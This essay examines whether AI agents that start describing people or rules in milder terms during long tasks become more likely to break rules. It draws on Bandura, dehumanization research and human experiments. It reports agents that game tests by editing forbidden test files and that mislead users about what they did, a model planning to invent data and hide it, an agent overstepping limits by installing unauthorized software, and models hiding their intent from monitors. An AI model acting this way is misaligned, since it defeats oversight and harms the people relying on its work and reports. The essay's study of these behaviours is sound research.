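# Euphemistic Relabeling as an Early Signal of Norm Drift in AI Agents

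## The claim and the terms it uses

Euphemistic relabeling means replacing an earlier or plainer description of a person, a system or an act with one that makes harm or rule-breaking harder to see. One hypothesis is that when an AI agent partway through a long job starts to describe people, systems or tasks in milder or less human terms, it becomes more likely to break a rule later. If so, someone reading the agent's notes could spot the risk before the agent breaks a rule. No published study appears to have tested this directly, so the evidence has to come from research on related questions.

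An invented session shows the pattern. A company assigns an agent to get a bug fix into a public software library. Only the library's maintainer, a volunteer, can approve the change, and the agent's instructions forbid it to use anyone else's login. In the first hour the agent writes in its notes, "The maintainer's account has to approve this. I'll message her and wait." She doesn't answer. By the fourth hour the agent is writing "the endpoint still rejects the change". An endpoint is the network address at which a service accepts requests, so the word is accurate enough, but the note no longer mentions the maintainer. In the seventh hour the agent writes "need to clear the blocker".

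All three phrases have the same referent, meaning they refer to the same thing. But the second phrase leaves out the owner, and the third describes what is left as an obstacle, which is something people remove. The hypothesis predicts that this agent is now more likely to do something like log in with a password it found in an old file. Because this is a claim about probability, it needs a comparison with a second agent that has the same job and the same seven hours of silence, but whose notes still say "the maintainer's account". The second agent should break the rule less often.

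### Agents, sessions and transcripts

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) describes it as a model that uses tools on its own before it reports back to the user. The agents in that paper use tools to read files, write code and run tests. The model reads its instructions and writes a next step, a program carries out that step, and the result is added to the text the model reads before writing another. Every later decision is therefore based partly on the agent's own earlier words.

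Sessions vary widely in length. The agents in Ozer and colleagues' study had at most 20 turns and used a median of eight, which leaves little room for their vocabulary to shift. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of that year's AI incidents, describes four cases in which one of Anthropic's Claude models worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. A session that long can exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, in which case the agent writes a summary and continues from it. If the summary mentions a blocker but leaves out the maintainer, the agent has only the new label to work from.

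*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines a transcript as the log of an agent's activity on a task: the initial instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. The institute's tests generate thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. A monitor is a person or, more often at that volume, another model that reads transcripts to find unwanted behaviour.

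The chain of thought, the text a model writes to itself before it acts or answers, is the most interesting part for the hypothesis, but it has two weaknesses as evidence. Some developers release only a summary, as Ozer and Nti (2026) found with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, and a summary may not keep the model's wording. The text also may not reflect what drove the action. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat such traces as accounts, the way a sociologist treats an offender's story, and use "believed" or "sought" only to report what a trace contains.

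### Norms and violations

A norm is a limit on what the agent may do, and a violation is an action that crosses that limit. Norms can come from the instructions for the job, the developer's rules for the model, or ordinary ethics. For every incident they study, Lemieux and Abouzeid name the norm and the audience that holds it, which may be the user, the developer, or a third party whose system the agent touched. These audiences can disagree. For example, a company that badly wants its bug fix might not mind the borrowed password, but the maintainer would.

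Violations have to be identified from what the agent did, because if mild wording counted as evidence of a violation, the hypothesis would be true by definition. Ozer and Nti used a clear measure of this kind. They gave models 20 small programming tasks, each with five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the written specification, so code that followed the specification could not pass them all. They counted an agent as cheating if software found that it had edited the test file, which its instructions forbade, or that its final code passed the contradicting test once the researchers had restored the original tests.

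The base rate is the share of all sessions that contain a violation. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute ran 122 cybersecurity tests of agents and found unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, or about 8%. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off, so this figure is not an estimate of the base rate in ordinary use.

Norm drift is a gradual change in what an agent treats as permitted. Observers infer it from the agent's words and actions rather than seeing it directly, and the hypothesis is that the words change first. Drift can also spread across linked sessions. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board before the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and a phrase in one agent's post could enter the working text of another. Norm drift is different from a change of style, which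 can happen while the agent still follows the same rules. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes agents that start a long session with a distinctive voice and end it with correct but hollow answers.

### What counts as relabeling

The relabeled thing can be a person, as when a debt-collection agent writes "Mr. Osei, who says he has already paid" in the morning and "the unresolved record" in the afternoon. This is also dehumanizing language, which is wording that denies people a mind, feelings or individuality, or likens them to animals or objects. An agent can also relabel a system, as when "the hospital's live booking system" becomes "the data source".

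There are real examples for tasks. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, one agent built on Qwen3.7-Plus edited the forbidden test file and argued in its reasoning that "the fix was necessary". The test was wrong, so "fix" is a defensible description of the edit, but it leaves out that the agent had been told not to make it.

Many changes in wording are innocent. A rough check is whether someone who has not read the earlier phrases could still tell from the new one that somebody might get hurt or that a rule restricts the action. "Maint. acct." passes this check, but "the blocker" does not. Technical jargon is harder to judge because programmers routinely use words like "endpoint" and "blocker" in innocent sessions. An agent that wrote "endpoint" from the start has not relabeled anything, unless its instructions gave a plainer description that it dropped.

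Models also develop their own jargon. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, quote a sentence in the style of Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land," which means that only owners can merge. The phrasing is odd, but the restriction is still clear, and if anything "owner-gated" emphasizes it. Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the average statistical distance between how people would write the reasoning and answer to a prompt and how the model does. They prove that training which rewards only correct final answers puts no upper limit on that distance, since the reward does not depend on how the reasoning is worded. So a model's vocabulary can become strange for reasons unrelated to norms. That change also builds up over training, whereas relabeling happens within a session or across linked sessions.

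Inward relabeling, which changes the description an agent works from, is separate from outward deception, which changes what others read. Anthropic's case studies of misbehaving models include agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript. An agent can do all of that while keeping its own notes plain. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that, during training, wrote themselves instructions to conceal mistakes. One proposed to invent data and "be transparent only if asked". A note like that doesn't hide the plan from the agent that wrote it.

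The difference is easy to see in Ozer and Nti, who compare agents' reasoning with their reports. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent had to write a temperature converter, and a faulty test expected 100°C to convert to 210°F instead of 212°F. In the summary of its reasoning, the agent considered a trick value, "although that feels like cheating". It told the user that the code preserves the test suite's "explicit 100°C calibration expectation". This euphemism appears only in the text for the user, so it is poor evidence of inward relabeling. A DeepSeek agent, however, redescribed a rule in the reasoning it was working from. It wrote that the ban on editing tests "might be a standard instruction that's there for the normal case", and it edited the file.

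When an agent reasons as if someone will read its reasoning, it is harder to tell whether an excuse eases the agent's next step or prepares a defence. The Qwen agent that called its edit necessary added that a human auditor should understand. That excuse could have done either or both.

### Three readings of the same pattern

If relabeling comes before violations more often than expected by chance, at least three explanations would fit, and they lead to different advice.

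The label may help to cause the violation. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people switch off self-condemnation while doing harm, and he counted euphemism among them. Applied to models, the term can only describe text and behaviour, but a label could affect behaviour without any conscience being involved, because a model writes each step from the text before it. Text about a blocker tends to continue with ways to remove it, while text about a volunteer's account more naturally continues with asking her. If this causal reading is right, the label is a real warning sign and violations are easy to prevent. Restoring the phrase "the maintainer's account" to the notes should reduce them even if nothing else about the task changes.

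The closest experiment does not establish that much. Ozer and colleagues gave teams of three agents impossible coding tasks and added a scripted teammate. When the teammate announced that it had cheated and that "everyone does it", 66.2% of the agents cheated, compared with 62.9% when it stayed silent, and some of the cheaters described cheating as "the team norm". But the message combined an example, a method and an excuse, so how much the excuse contributed is unknown.

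The label and the violation may instead share a cause, and pressure is the obvious candidate. Seven hours without an answer could lead an agent to call "the maintainer's account" "the blocker" and also tempt it to use the stray password, without either change causing the other. Pressure does seem to affect violations. Among the three models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's main experiment, cheating rose from 68% to 86% when the instructions mentioned repeated failure and criticism, though this result was exploratory. The researchers later told agents that the specification takes priority over a contradicting test, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. Cheating fell to zero across 280 episodes, though the researchers hadn't tried to change the agents' vocabulary. This fits a shared cause well but doesn't prove it, because an agent with no conflict to resolve also has no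 need for a label that excuses a violation.

If pressure causes both relabeling and violations, relabeling can still predict violations as long as it appears first. It may not add much for a monitor that can already see six failed attempts in the transcript. Prevention in that case has to change the task itself, by giving the agent clearer instructions or an honest way to stop.

Alternatively, an agent may decide first and use the label afterward to justify the decision. In the team experiment, 86.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents and 67.8% of agents built on the model Kimi K3 had written code that passed the faulty test on their first run, before the scripted teammate posted anything. Those agents did not need a teammate's excuse to cheat. Yet Kimi agents that cheated called it normal more often after the teammate's confession (19.6%) than after silence (8.0%). Given the timing, part of that rise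 may be justification adopted after the act. One of them read the confession and concluded, "That validates the approach." If labels generally work like this, a warning based on them can come no earlier than the decision and will often come after the violation. In that case, a barrier at the point of action helps, such as a login system that refuses the borrowed password.

Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that criminologists have long claimed that offenders excuse an act before committing it, but could never check because they collected the excuses afterwards. An agent's trace exists before the act, so it can show that the label preceded the violation. But the decision to commit the violation may leave no mark in the text, so the trace cannot show that the label came before that decision. Testing whether the label causes the violation therefore requires experiments in which someone changes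 the label and observes what the agent does.

A symptom can predict a problem without causing it, in which case changing the symptom won't prevent the problem. A developer who trained agents never to write "blocker" might lose a warning sign without reducing the number of stolen passwords. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite a similar experiment, in which models penalised during training for "bad thoughts" in their reasoning kept misbehaving but hid their intent.

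### How early is early

Relabeling is an early signal only if the wording changes long enough before the violation for someone to act. The interval between a warning sign and the violation is called the lead time. *Measuring What Persists* points out that when an agent loses its character, human raters notice that it no longer sounds right only after the change has been there for a while. Engineers call a sign that appears this late a lagging indicator.

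How much time is enough depends on who has to respond. When an alert went off during its July tests, the AI Security Institute began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had terminated every run within an hour. But its specialists were already running the test, and they were reacting to something an agent had done. They would probably have responded more slowly if an agent had only started using a different noun.

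An incident at a university laboratory left far less time than that. Cuadros and Maiga (2026) reconstruct it from system logs in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*. The lab's main agent had recommended installing a software tool, and an oversight agent had told it to stand down. Six hours later, the lead researcher forwarded a social media thread about the same tool and asked for any insights from the day. Within two minutes, the main agent recast the tool as the solution to a configuration problem. The researcher answered "continué", by which he usually meant "keep talking". The agent took this as approval and started the installation around minute three. It added 107 unauthorized components, overwrote a registry and tried to run an administrator command before he stopped it at minute twelve.

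Recasting a forbidden tool as a solution is close enough to a euphemism that the timing is still informative. The change in wording gave at most three minutes' warning. A human team on the institute's schedule would have arrived after the damage, and only an automatic pause on installations or a researcher who happened to be watching could have responded in time. A session of 10 or 34 hours could allow much more warning if the wording shifts in the fourth hour rather than in the last few minutes.

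## Why relabeling might lead to violations

The best-known explanation of how softer words could make harm easier is in Albert Bandura's *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999). Bandura was writing about soldiers, executioners and arms dealers, and his explanation depends on guilt, which nobody has shown that language models feel. Even if he is right about people, a similar effect in AI agents would need a different mechanism.

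### Bandura's account

People learn moral standards as they grow up. They then watch their own conduct, compare it with those standards, and feel self-respect or self-condemnation. They avoid violating the standards because they expect to condemn themselves if they do. A clerk tempted to take $50 from the till leaves it there because he expects to feel like a thief.

People's standards restrain them only when something activates those standards, and Bandura thinks people have many ways of keeping them inactive. If the clerk thinks of the $50 as an advance on his wages, he can take it and still believe that stealing is wrong, because taking an advance doesn't seem to him like stealing.

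Bandura describes eight mechanisms of this kind and groups them by what the person reinterprets: the act, their own part in it, its effects, or the victim. The notes in the table are invented and continue the example of the bug fix, the silent maintainer and the stray password.

| What changes | Mechanism | How it works | Possible note by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Moral justification | Presents the harm as serving a worthy purpose | "Thousands of users need this fix" |
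| The act | Euphemistic labeling | Gives the harm a harmless name | "Clear the blocker" |
| The act | Advantageous comparison | Sets the act beside something worse | "Better than leaving the bug live" |
| One's own part | Displacement of responsibility | Treats an authority as the one who is really acting | "The company wants this merged today" |
| One's own part | Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the act over a group, or over small tasks that each look harmless | "Another agent found the password" |
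| The effects | Disregard or distortion of consequences | Ignores, plays down or disbelieves the damage | "No impact on anyone" |
| The victim | Dehumanization | Denies the victim feelings, hopes and concerns | "The endpoint rejects the change" |
| The victim | Attribution of blame | Makes the victim or the circumstances responsible | "She should have answered" |

Euphemisms work in several ways. Some make the act sound milder, as when soldiers "waste" people or the nuclear industry calls an explosion an "energetic disassembly". Others leave out the person who acted. Bandura quotes a driver who demolished a telephone pole and told the police that the pole "was approaching". People also borrow the vocabulary of a respectable activity. The Watergate conspirators, for example, called their conspiracy a "game plan" and themselves "team players". An agent doesn't need to borrow such a vocabulary,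 because it already uses the respectable terms of software work.

Examples like these show that euphemisms often accompany harm, but not that they cause it. Calling a plane crash an "involuntary conversion", for instance, doesn't cause the crash. For the causal claim, Bandura relies on a 1975 experiment in which people behaved more cruelly when assault had a gentler name.

Dehumanization instead changes how people see the victim. Bandura argues that people find it difficult to hurt someone they see as a person, because that person's pain is distressing to watch. He repeats a story from Primo Levi about a Nazi camp commandant who was asked why the Nazis degraded prisoners they were going to kill anyway. The commandant answered that it made the work less distressing for the men who ran the gas chambers.

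Bandura thinks the effect also works in reverse. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson saw a frightened woman carrying a baby, with another child holding on to her leg. He put his helicopter in the line of fire and ordered his gunner to shoot at American soldiers if they tried to harm the villagers. He later explained that the villagers "were looking at me for help". An agent is less likely to be corrected this way, because it works mostly from text, which may mention only an endpoint.

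Moral disengagement is usually gradual. People start with milder acts that they can tolerate with some discomfort, the discomfort fades with repetition, and the acts get worse. One of Bandura's cases is a prison guard who was paid an extra $35 each time he strapped a condemned man's legs to the chair in a gas chamber, which he called "baby-sitting". At first he thought about the executions when he got home, but over the course of 126 of them the work became "just another job".

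We can't tell from the story whether the word "baby-sitting" made it easier for the guard to strap in the next man, or whether he started using it because he had already strapped in dozens.

### Whether the words change before, during or after the act

In Bandura's account, relabeling mostly comes before the violation. He writes that people do not ordinarily do harm until they have justified it to themselves. In his gradual cases, though, each act also weakens self-reproof, so a new label could follow one act and make the next one easier.

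The criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza made a similar argument about juvenile delinquents in 1957. They believed that most delinquents accept ordinary rules and need an excuse to break them without feeling guilty. Sykes and Matza listed five "techniques of neutralization": denying responsibility, denying that anyone got hurt, denying that the victim deserves sympathy, condemning the people who condemn you, and appealing to a higher loyalty, such as loyalty to friends. They accepted that people also use these excuses afterward, but argued that the excuses often come before the act and make it possible.

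In 2004, the psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick introduced the term "ethical fading" for when people making a decision lose sight of its ethical side and see only a practical problem. They name euphemism as one of the causes. A manager who has to "right-size" a department may spend all afternoon comparing costs without asking how to treat the people in it, and she won't look for an excuse because she hasn't noticed an ethical question.

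Relabeling can also come after the first violation, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan found in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. The design did not allow for hot gas to damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but engineers repeatedly found such damage. Each time a shuttle returned safely, they expanded their idea of what was normal, and official documents described the damage as an "acceptable risk". That label then made the next deviation routine. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

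What a monitor should look for depends on which account is right. If Bandura or Sykes and Matza are right about the order, relabeling can appear before an agent has done anything wrong. If agents behave more like Vaughan's engineers, the earliest sign is a small breach that nobody stopped, such as a few more login attempts than the rules allow, and the new vocabulary comes later. Ethical fading would be the hardest to catch, because an agent that has stopped mentioning the rule in its notes might not write down any excuse for breaking it.

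### Does seeing people as less human lead to harm?

The psychologist Nick Haslam divides dehumanization into two types. Animalistic dehumanization means denying that people have the traits that separate humans from animals, such as civility, rationality and moral sensibility. Mechanistic dehumanization means denying that they have the emotion, warmth, depth and agency that separate humans from machines. An agent that calls a maintainer an endpoint is using mechanistic language. Haslam's types don't specify when dehumanization happens, so they are compatible with any of the orders above.

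In *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2021), the psychologist Harriet Over disputed the idea that people harm others because they see them as less than human. She doubts that perpetrators see their victims this way. A Nazi text of 1939 called Jews parasites and worms, but it also called them swindlers and thieves, which are words for human wrongdoers. People also use animals to represent their own side, as American revolutionaries did when they put a rattlesnake on a flag. And people can associate a group with an animal without thinking the two are alike, just as a rat can learn that a grey square means food without trying to eat the square.

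Over also thinks that Haslam's list of human traits is too flattering. He based it on asking people which traits set humans apart from other species and which are characteristic of humans. She suggests that if he had asked how humans differ from angels, people would have mentioned greed, jealousy and spite. People readily attribute those traits to their enemies, and so credit them with human minds.

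Over also doubts that seeing people as "less human" leads to harming them. Babies lack refinement and maturity, yet their parents devote themselves to them. In Britain, the animal charity RSPCA receives substantially more in donations than Shelter, the best-known charity for homeless people. Some victims suffer precisely because their attackers see them as human. Torturers, for example, try to humiliate their victims, which nobody would try to do to a rat. Over's own explanation is that words like "louse" are efficient insults, because a single word conveys threat, contamination and low status.

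Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, replied that she was attacking a straw man. In their view, dehumanization means seeing some people as less human than others, to varying degrees, and its link to harm is only probabilistic. They also noted that some research examines dehumanization as a justification after the harm, which makes it harder to treat dehumanization simply as a warning sign.

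Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2020), in *Commentary on Over (2020)*, agreed that Over had exaggerated her opponents' position. But they thought she was right that researchers had assumed, without testing, that seeing a humanlike mind in someone is enough to produce moral concern. They also agreed that her example of the baby raises the question of whether such a mind is necessary for moral concern.

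In *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, Over answered by asking what evidence would prove the idea wrong. Her example was guilt, which studies found people attribute more to their own group than to outsiders. Because guilt is unpleasant, researchers took this as a sign that people see outsiders as less human, not that they favor their own group. But guilt leads people to repair the harm they have done, so crediting someone with it is a compliment. Over proposed repeating such studies with antisocial traits and emotions as well. As *Dehumanization after all* recounts, Enock and colleagues balanced desirable and undesirable traits in seven experiments, and their results supported Over. Vaes later repeated some of that work, also measuring how human each trait seemed to people, and found dehumanization beyond ordinary prejudice. In *A Process Account of Dehumanization*, Vaes, Dapor and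 colleagues (2026) still concede that Over exposed "an important weakness" in measures that use lists of traits.

The best evidence that dehumanization is more than dislike comes from *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025). The paper combines existing studies covering 128,022 people and finds that dehumanization is linked to support for violence even after accounting for dislike. In its new surveys on four conflicts, 59% of the 1,180 people asked after rating a group as less than fully human said they meant it literally.

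This applies less to agents than it seems to. Landry and colleagues studied people who openly regard a group as less than human, which they distinguish from merely overlooking that someone has a mind. An agent that writes "The endpoint rejects the change" is at most overlooking a mind. The wording isn't hostile, and the agent may have copied "endpoint" from an error message. Landry and colleagues do suggest that different varieties of dehumanization may promote different kinds of violence, including instrumental violence, which people commit to get something else. Instrumental violence would be the closest match to an agent trying to get its bug fix approved.

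Over's objections also suggest a gap in the hypothesis. The note "She should have answered" in the table blames the maintainer, and only a person can be at fault for not answering. An agent could describe her in increasingly human and hostile terms ("she is stalling") before stealing the same password. A monitor that looked only for a shift toward describing people as objects would miss this.

### What could take the place of guilt

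In Bandura's account, self-condemnation keeps people from doing wrong, and euphemisms remove that restraint. If a language model has no self-condemnation, euphemisms can't affect it in this way. Sykes and Matza's argument has the same problem, since it holds that delinquents need excuses only because they would otherwise feel guilty.

Ethical fading carries over more easily. Training a model to respect certain limits can help only if the model's text makes it reasonably clear that a limit applies. "Log in with the maintainer's password" makes this clearer than "authenticate and clear the blocker". Normalization of deviance can also happen without guilt. It depends on a record of earlier breaches that had no consequences, and a long transcript can provide one.

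There are at least three ways a model could link mild words to bad acts without feeling anything, and the simplest is imitation. Models learn to predict human writing, including war memoirs, court records and crime novels in which people rename their victims and then hurt them, and a model could reproduce that sequence. Imitation should produce a fairly strong link for a phrase like "collateral damage", which people mostly use near real harm, and a weak one for "clear the blocker", because ordinary work follows that phrase in most of the training text that contains it.

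The words already in the transcript could also steer the agent directly, since a model writes each step based on the text before it. If this is the mechanism, "blocker" should have the same effect whether the agent came up with it, a user typed it or another agent posted it. The effect could also build up, because models tend to reuse terms already in their context.

Training could strengthen the link further. Developers often train agents by letting them attempt a task many times and rewarding the successful attempts. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a coding task that it can pass only by cheating, and the scoring software doesn't detect the cheating. In 50 attempts, the model begins by reasoning that the ban on editing tests is meant for normal cases, and it cheats in 30 of them. In the other 50, it begins by stating the rule plainly, and it cheats in 10.

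One common training method compares each attempt with the average, then makes the text of better attempts more likely and the text of worse ones less likely. Here 40 of the 100 attempts pass, so the average score is 0.4. Each pass counts as +0.6 and each failure as −0.4. The totals are:

- **Excuse:** 30 × 0.6 − 20 × 0.4 = +10
- **Plain statement of the rule:** 10 × 0.6 − 40 × 0.4 = −10

Nobody set out to reward the excuse, but training makes it more common, and it makes the plain statement rarer.

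If both openings had led to cheating 20 times out of 50, both totals would have been zero. On average, then, reward reinforces an excuse only if the excuse already makes cheating more likely, so this process needs imitation or the steering effect of words to get started. An excuse that the model writes after it has finished cheating isn't reinforced on average, because it can't change the score.

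Experiments could distinguish between these explanations. If imitation is enough to explain the link between mild words and violations, a model that has only learned to predict text should show it. If reward matters, the link should strengthen during training with rewards and be strongest in tasks like the ones the model practiced. If the words themselves affect the agent's behavior, changing a label halfway through a session should change what the agent does next.

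### The dispute over describing agents in human terms

In early September 2026, people argued publicly about whether to describe AI agents in terms of human psychology. In an essay about the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had described three "civilizations" of agents that rose and fell, with members who sacrificed themselves for the group.

Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) reported the neuroscientist Anil Seth's objection that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, he also warned that Patel's language could distract from OpenAI's lax safeguards and persuade people that AI systems are conscious and deserve legal rights. The economist Christian Catalini blamed training instead of intent, because the agents were solving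 the kind of problem that developers had repeatedly trained them on. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) argued that words like "wanting" bring in assumptions about sentience. She also objected to describing commercial AI companies as neutral labs, a euphemism used by people rather than agents.

Patel replied that he saw no value in avoiding the language of intention and collaboration when the behavior made no sense without it. The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, developed this into an argument about prediction. The facts fit both the description that the agents decided to work together and the description that their training data conditioned them to take certain actions, but the first covers much more of what happened. Some agents persuaded others to sacrifice themselves, some planned while others carried out the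 plans, and some argued or refused to cooperate. Someone who thinks of agents as ordinary programs needs a new explanation for each of these behaviors.

Goedecke doesn't think this requires feelings. He points out that "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a chess program's move better than saying that it multiplies numbers, even though Stockfish doesn't think. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behavior the intentional stance.

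Seth and Goedecke are partly answering different questions. Seth may well be right that nothing in these systems feels anything, but knowing that an agent follows its code isn't enough to predict whether it will wait for the maintainer or use her password. Goedecke's approach at least yields a prediction, but his evidence is weaker than he suggests because he lists behaviors that everyone already knew about. He does say that people who thought of AI in human terms arguably predicted self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009, but a fair test would compare forecasts both sides made before the next incident.

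Describing a model in human terms also doesn't have to excuse the company that made it. Goedecke notes that if overenthusiastic OpenAI interns had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would still be to blame. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* similarly argues that AI companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them.

If Goedecke is right, Bandura's theory is a reasonable source of guesses about agents, but some will probably be wrong. The prison guard carried the effect of each execution into the next one. But an agent's underlying model normally stays the same while it works, so any drift during a session is in the text, and an agent that starts a new session without its old notes goes back to where it began.

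## Experiments on people

Experimenters can test Bandura's theory by changing only how they describe a person or an act. If people then behave worse, the description must be part of the reason. Researchers have tried this in several ways, and the effects range from large to none.

### A remark overheard before the shocks

Ed Diener and colleagues ran the 1975 experiment on gentler names for assault that Bandura cites. That year, Bandura, Underwood and Fromson published an experiment that changed the description of the victims instead.

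Seventy-two male college students supervised groups of other students, who were supposedly making decisions nearby. After each bad decision, the supervisors chose one of ten levels of electric shock, though nobody actually received the shocks. Beforehand, some supervisors overheard a remark that the group was perceptive and understanding, others heard that it was animalistic and rotten, and the rest heard nothing about its character.

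Supervisors gave the strongest shocks to the groups described as "animalistic" and the weakest to those described as "understanding". They also gave stronger shocks when they shared responsibility with other supervisors, but the description had a larger effect. When the shocks weren't improving anyone's decisions, supervisors increased them most for the "animalistic" groups. They gave the "understanding" groups mild shocks throughout, which suggests that a humane description can protect people even when a task is going badly.

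But "rotten" is an insult as well as a denial of humanity, so the supervisors may have disliked those groups more. There also seems to be no direct replication. In a dissertation on dehumanization and killing, Webber (2014) argued that problems with past research "cloud confidence" in the claim that dehumanization causes the behavior.

### The name of a game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The name of the game*, had Stanford undergraduates and Israeli fighter pilots play several rounds. Half of each group heard the game called by a name that suggested the stock market, such as the Wall Street Game, and the other half heard it called by a name like the Community Game.

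About two-thirds of the Stanford students cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, compared with about a third in the Wall Street Game. People who knew the players, such as the pilots' instructors, tried and failed to predict who would cooperate, and they expected the game's name to matter far less than it did.

Later experiments gave less consistent results. Many used the public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much of their money to put in a shared pot. The pot then grows, and everyone gets an equal share. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) reviews several of these experiments. The word "community" raised contributions in Switzerland and, slightly, in Norway, but lowered them in Germany, probably because *Gemeinschaft*, the German word for community, has negative associations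 there.

The effect has also reversed in games where one player moves first. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership*, Cartwright and Drouvelis found higher contributions when they called such a game the Wall Street game. Their later paper, *Social framing effects in leadership by example* (2024), reports two studies in which contributions were lowest in one version of the Community game, mainly because first movers gave less. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* also reports mixed results. If the same word can have opposite effects on people, a monitor with a fixed list of suspicious words would probably make many mistakes.

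Eriksson and Strimling ran their own test with American internet users. Each person had 100 units of money and was told that the game was called either the Teamwork Game or the Paying Taxes Game. When the money was imaginary, people said they would put in an average of 56.9 units in the Teamwork Game and 40.7 in the Paying Taxes Game. The effect size (Cohen's d), which is the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, was 0.59. When players had a chance of receiving real money, the averages were 58.6 and 49.9. The effect size fell to 0.28, and the difference was not statistically significant.

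The Community name may work mostly by changing what players expect from each other. Ellingsen and colleagues found in 2012 that the name stopped mattering when only one of the two players controlled their own move, or when the players moved in turn. Eriksson and Strimling, however, think taking turns may just make a game feel less like a collaboration. An agent deciding whether to use the silent maintainer's password is closer to the player who alone has control, so even a strong effect in the original game is weak evidence about that agent.

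In a more relevant experiment, Abbink and Hennig-Schmidt (2006) gave some players of a bribery game neutral instructions and gave others instructions that made it very clear the game was about bribery. According to Eriksson and Strimling, the two groups behaved similarly. If people bribe about as readily when the instructions make the bribery clear, mild wording can't be what makes them willing to do it, at least in that game.

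### Euphemisms that don't sound like lies

Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling the narrative*, tested euphemisms more directly. Across studies with a total of 1,906 US residents, they asked people to evaluate the same kind of act described in either agreeable or disagreeable terms. People judged an act more favorably when the description used an agreeable term, such as "enhanced interrogation" instead of "torture".

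A more detailed description of the act weakened this effect but didn't eliminate it. People also considered both kinds of wording largely truthful and rated speakers who used them as more moral and trustworthy than liars. Walker and colleagues conclude that a careful speaker can sway opinion while avoiding many of the consequences of getting caught in a lie.

The participants in these studies were judging someone else's act, which makes them more like a monitor than an agent. A monitor that reads "cleared the blocker" could judge the act too mildly and see nothing dishonest in the phrase. The result about detail suggests that the monitor should see the commands the agent ran as well as its description of them. It also suggests that wording could matter more in agents' short summaries of long sessions.

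Judgments like these can be hard to reproduce, though. Gino, Shu and Bazerman argued in 2010 that people are more lenient about wrongdoing when the victim is anonymous and when no harm results. *Nameless+harmless=blameless*, an entry in FORRT's replication catalog, records a failed 2025 attempt to repeat one of their experiments. Because the paper was about outcomes as well as anonymity, the failure doesn't show that names are irrelevant, but it is a reason not to assume that replacing "Mr. Osei" with "the record" will make people more lenient.

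### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, separated two motives for hurting someone. Instrumental violence is a means to another end, such as shooting someone to steal their money, an example from Behavioral Scientist's *Our Enemies Are Human. That's Why We Want To Kill Them*. In moral violence, people hurt someone because they think the person deserves it. Rai and colleagues expected dehumanization to increase only instrumental violence, because someone who wants to punish a person needs that person to feel the punishment and understand why.

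Researchers asked 363 Americans to imagine that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some were told they would get $2 million for doing it, and others that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. The researchers also varied how they described the stranger. One version called him John, a 29-year-old with brown hair and brown eyes who was "ambitious and imaginative, but also high-strung and insecure", and the other called him only a "man".

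Participants rated their willingness from 1 to 7:

| Reason for breaking the thumb | "John" | "Man" |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 3.90 | 4.64 |
| Punishment | 4.13 | 4.04 |

The difference between the two money groups has an effect size of about 0.33. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about a "man" would be more willing to break his thumb about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. So even if agents responded to labels just as strongly, a single change of label would be weak evidence about what a particular agent would do.

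This experiment avoids the problem with "rotten", because John has both good and bad traits. But his description is also longer and more specific, so people may have been responding to the detail rather than to his humanity. The description mattered for money and not for punishment, but the difference between those two effects fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.086).

The surveys in the same paper show a clearer difference, although they can't establish causes. Among 187 people, those who thought sweatshop workers and laboratory animals had less capacity to think and feel were more likely to approve of sweatshops and animal experiments (a correlation of −0.39). People's views of the minds of murderers and enemy soldiers were almost unrelated to their approval of executing murderers and killing soldiers in war (−0.01). Similarly, in a survey of 101 people about drone strikes,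 those who saw less humanity in Iraqi civilians were more approving of strikes that killed civilians as collateral damage, but those who saw less humanity in terrorists were no more approving of strikes that killed terrorists.

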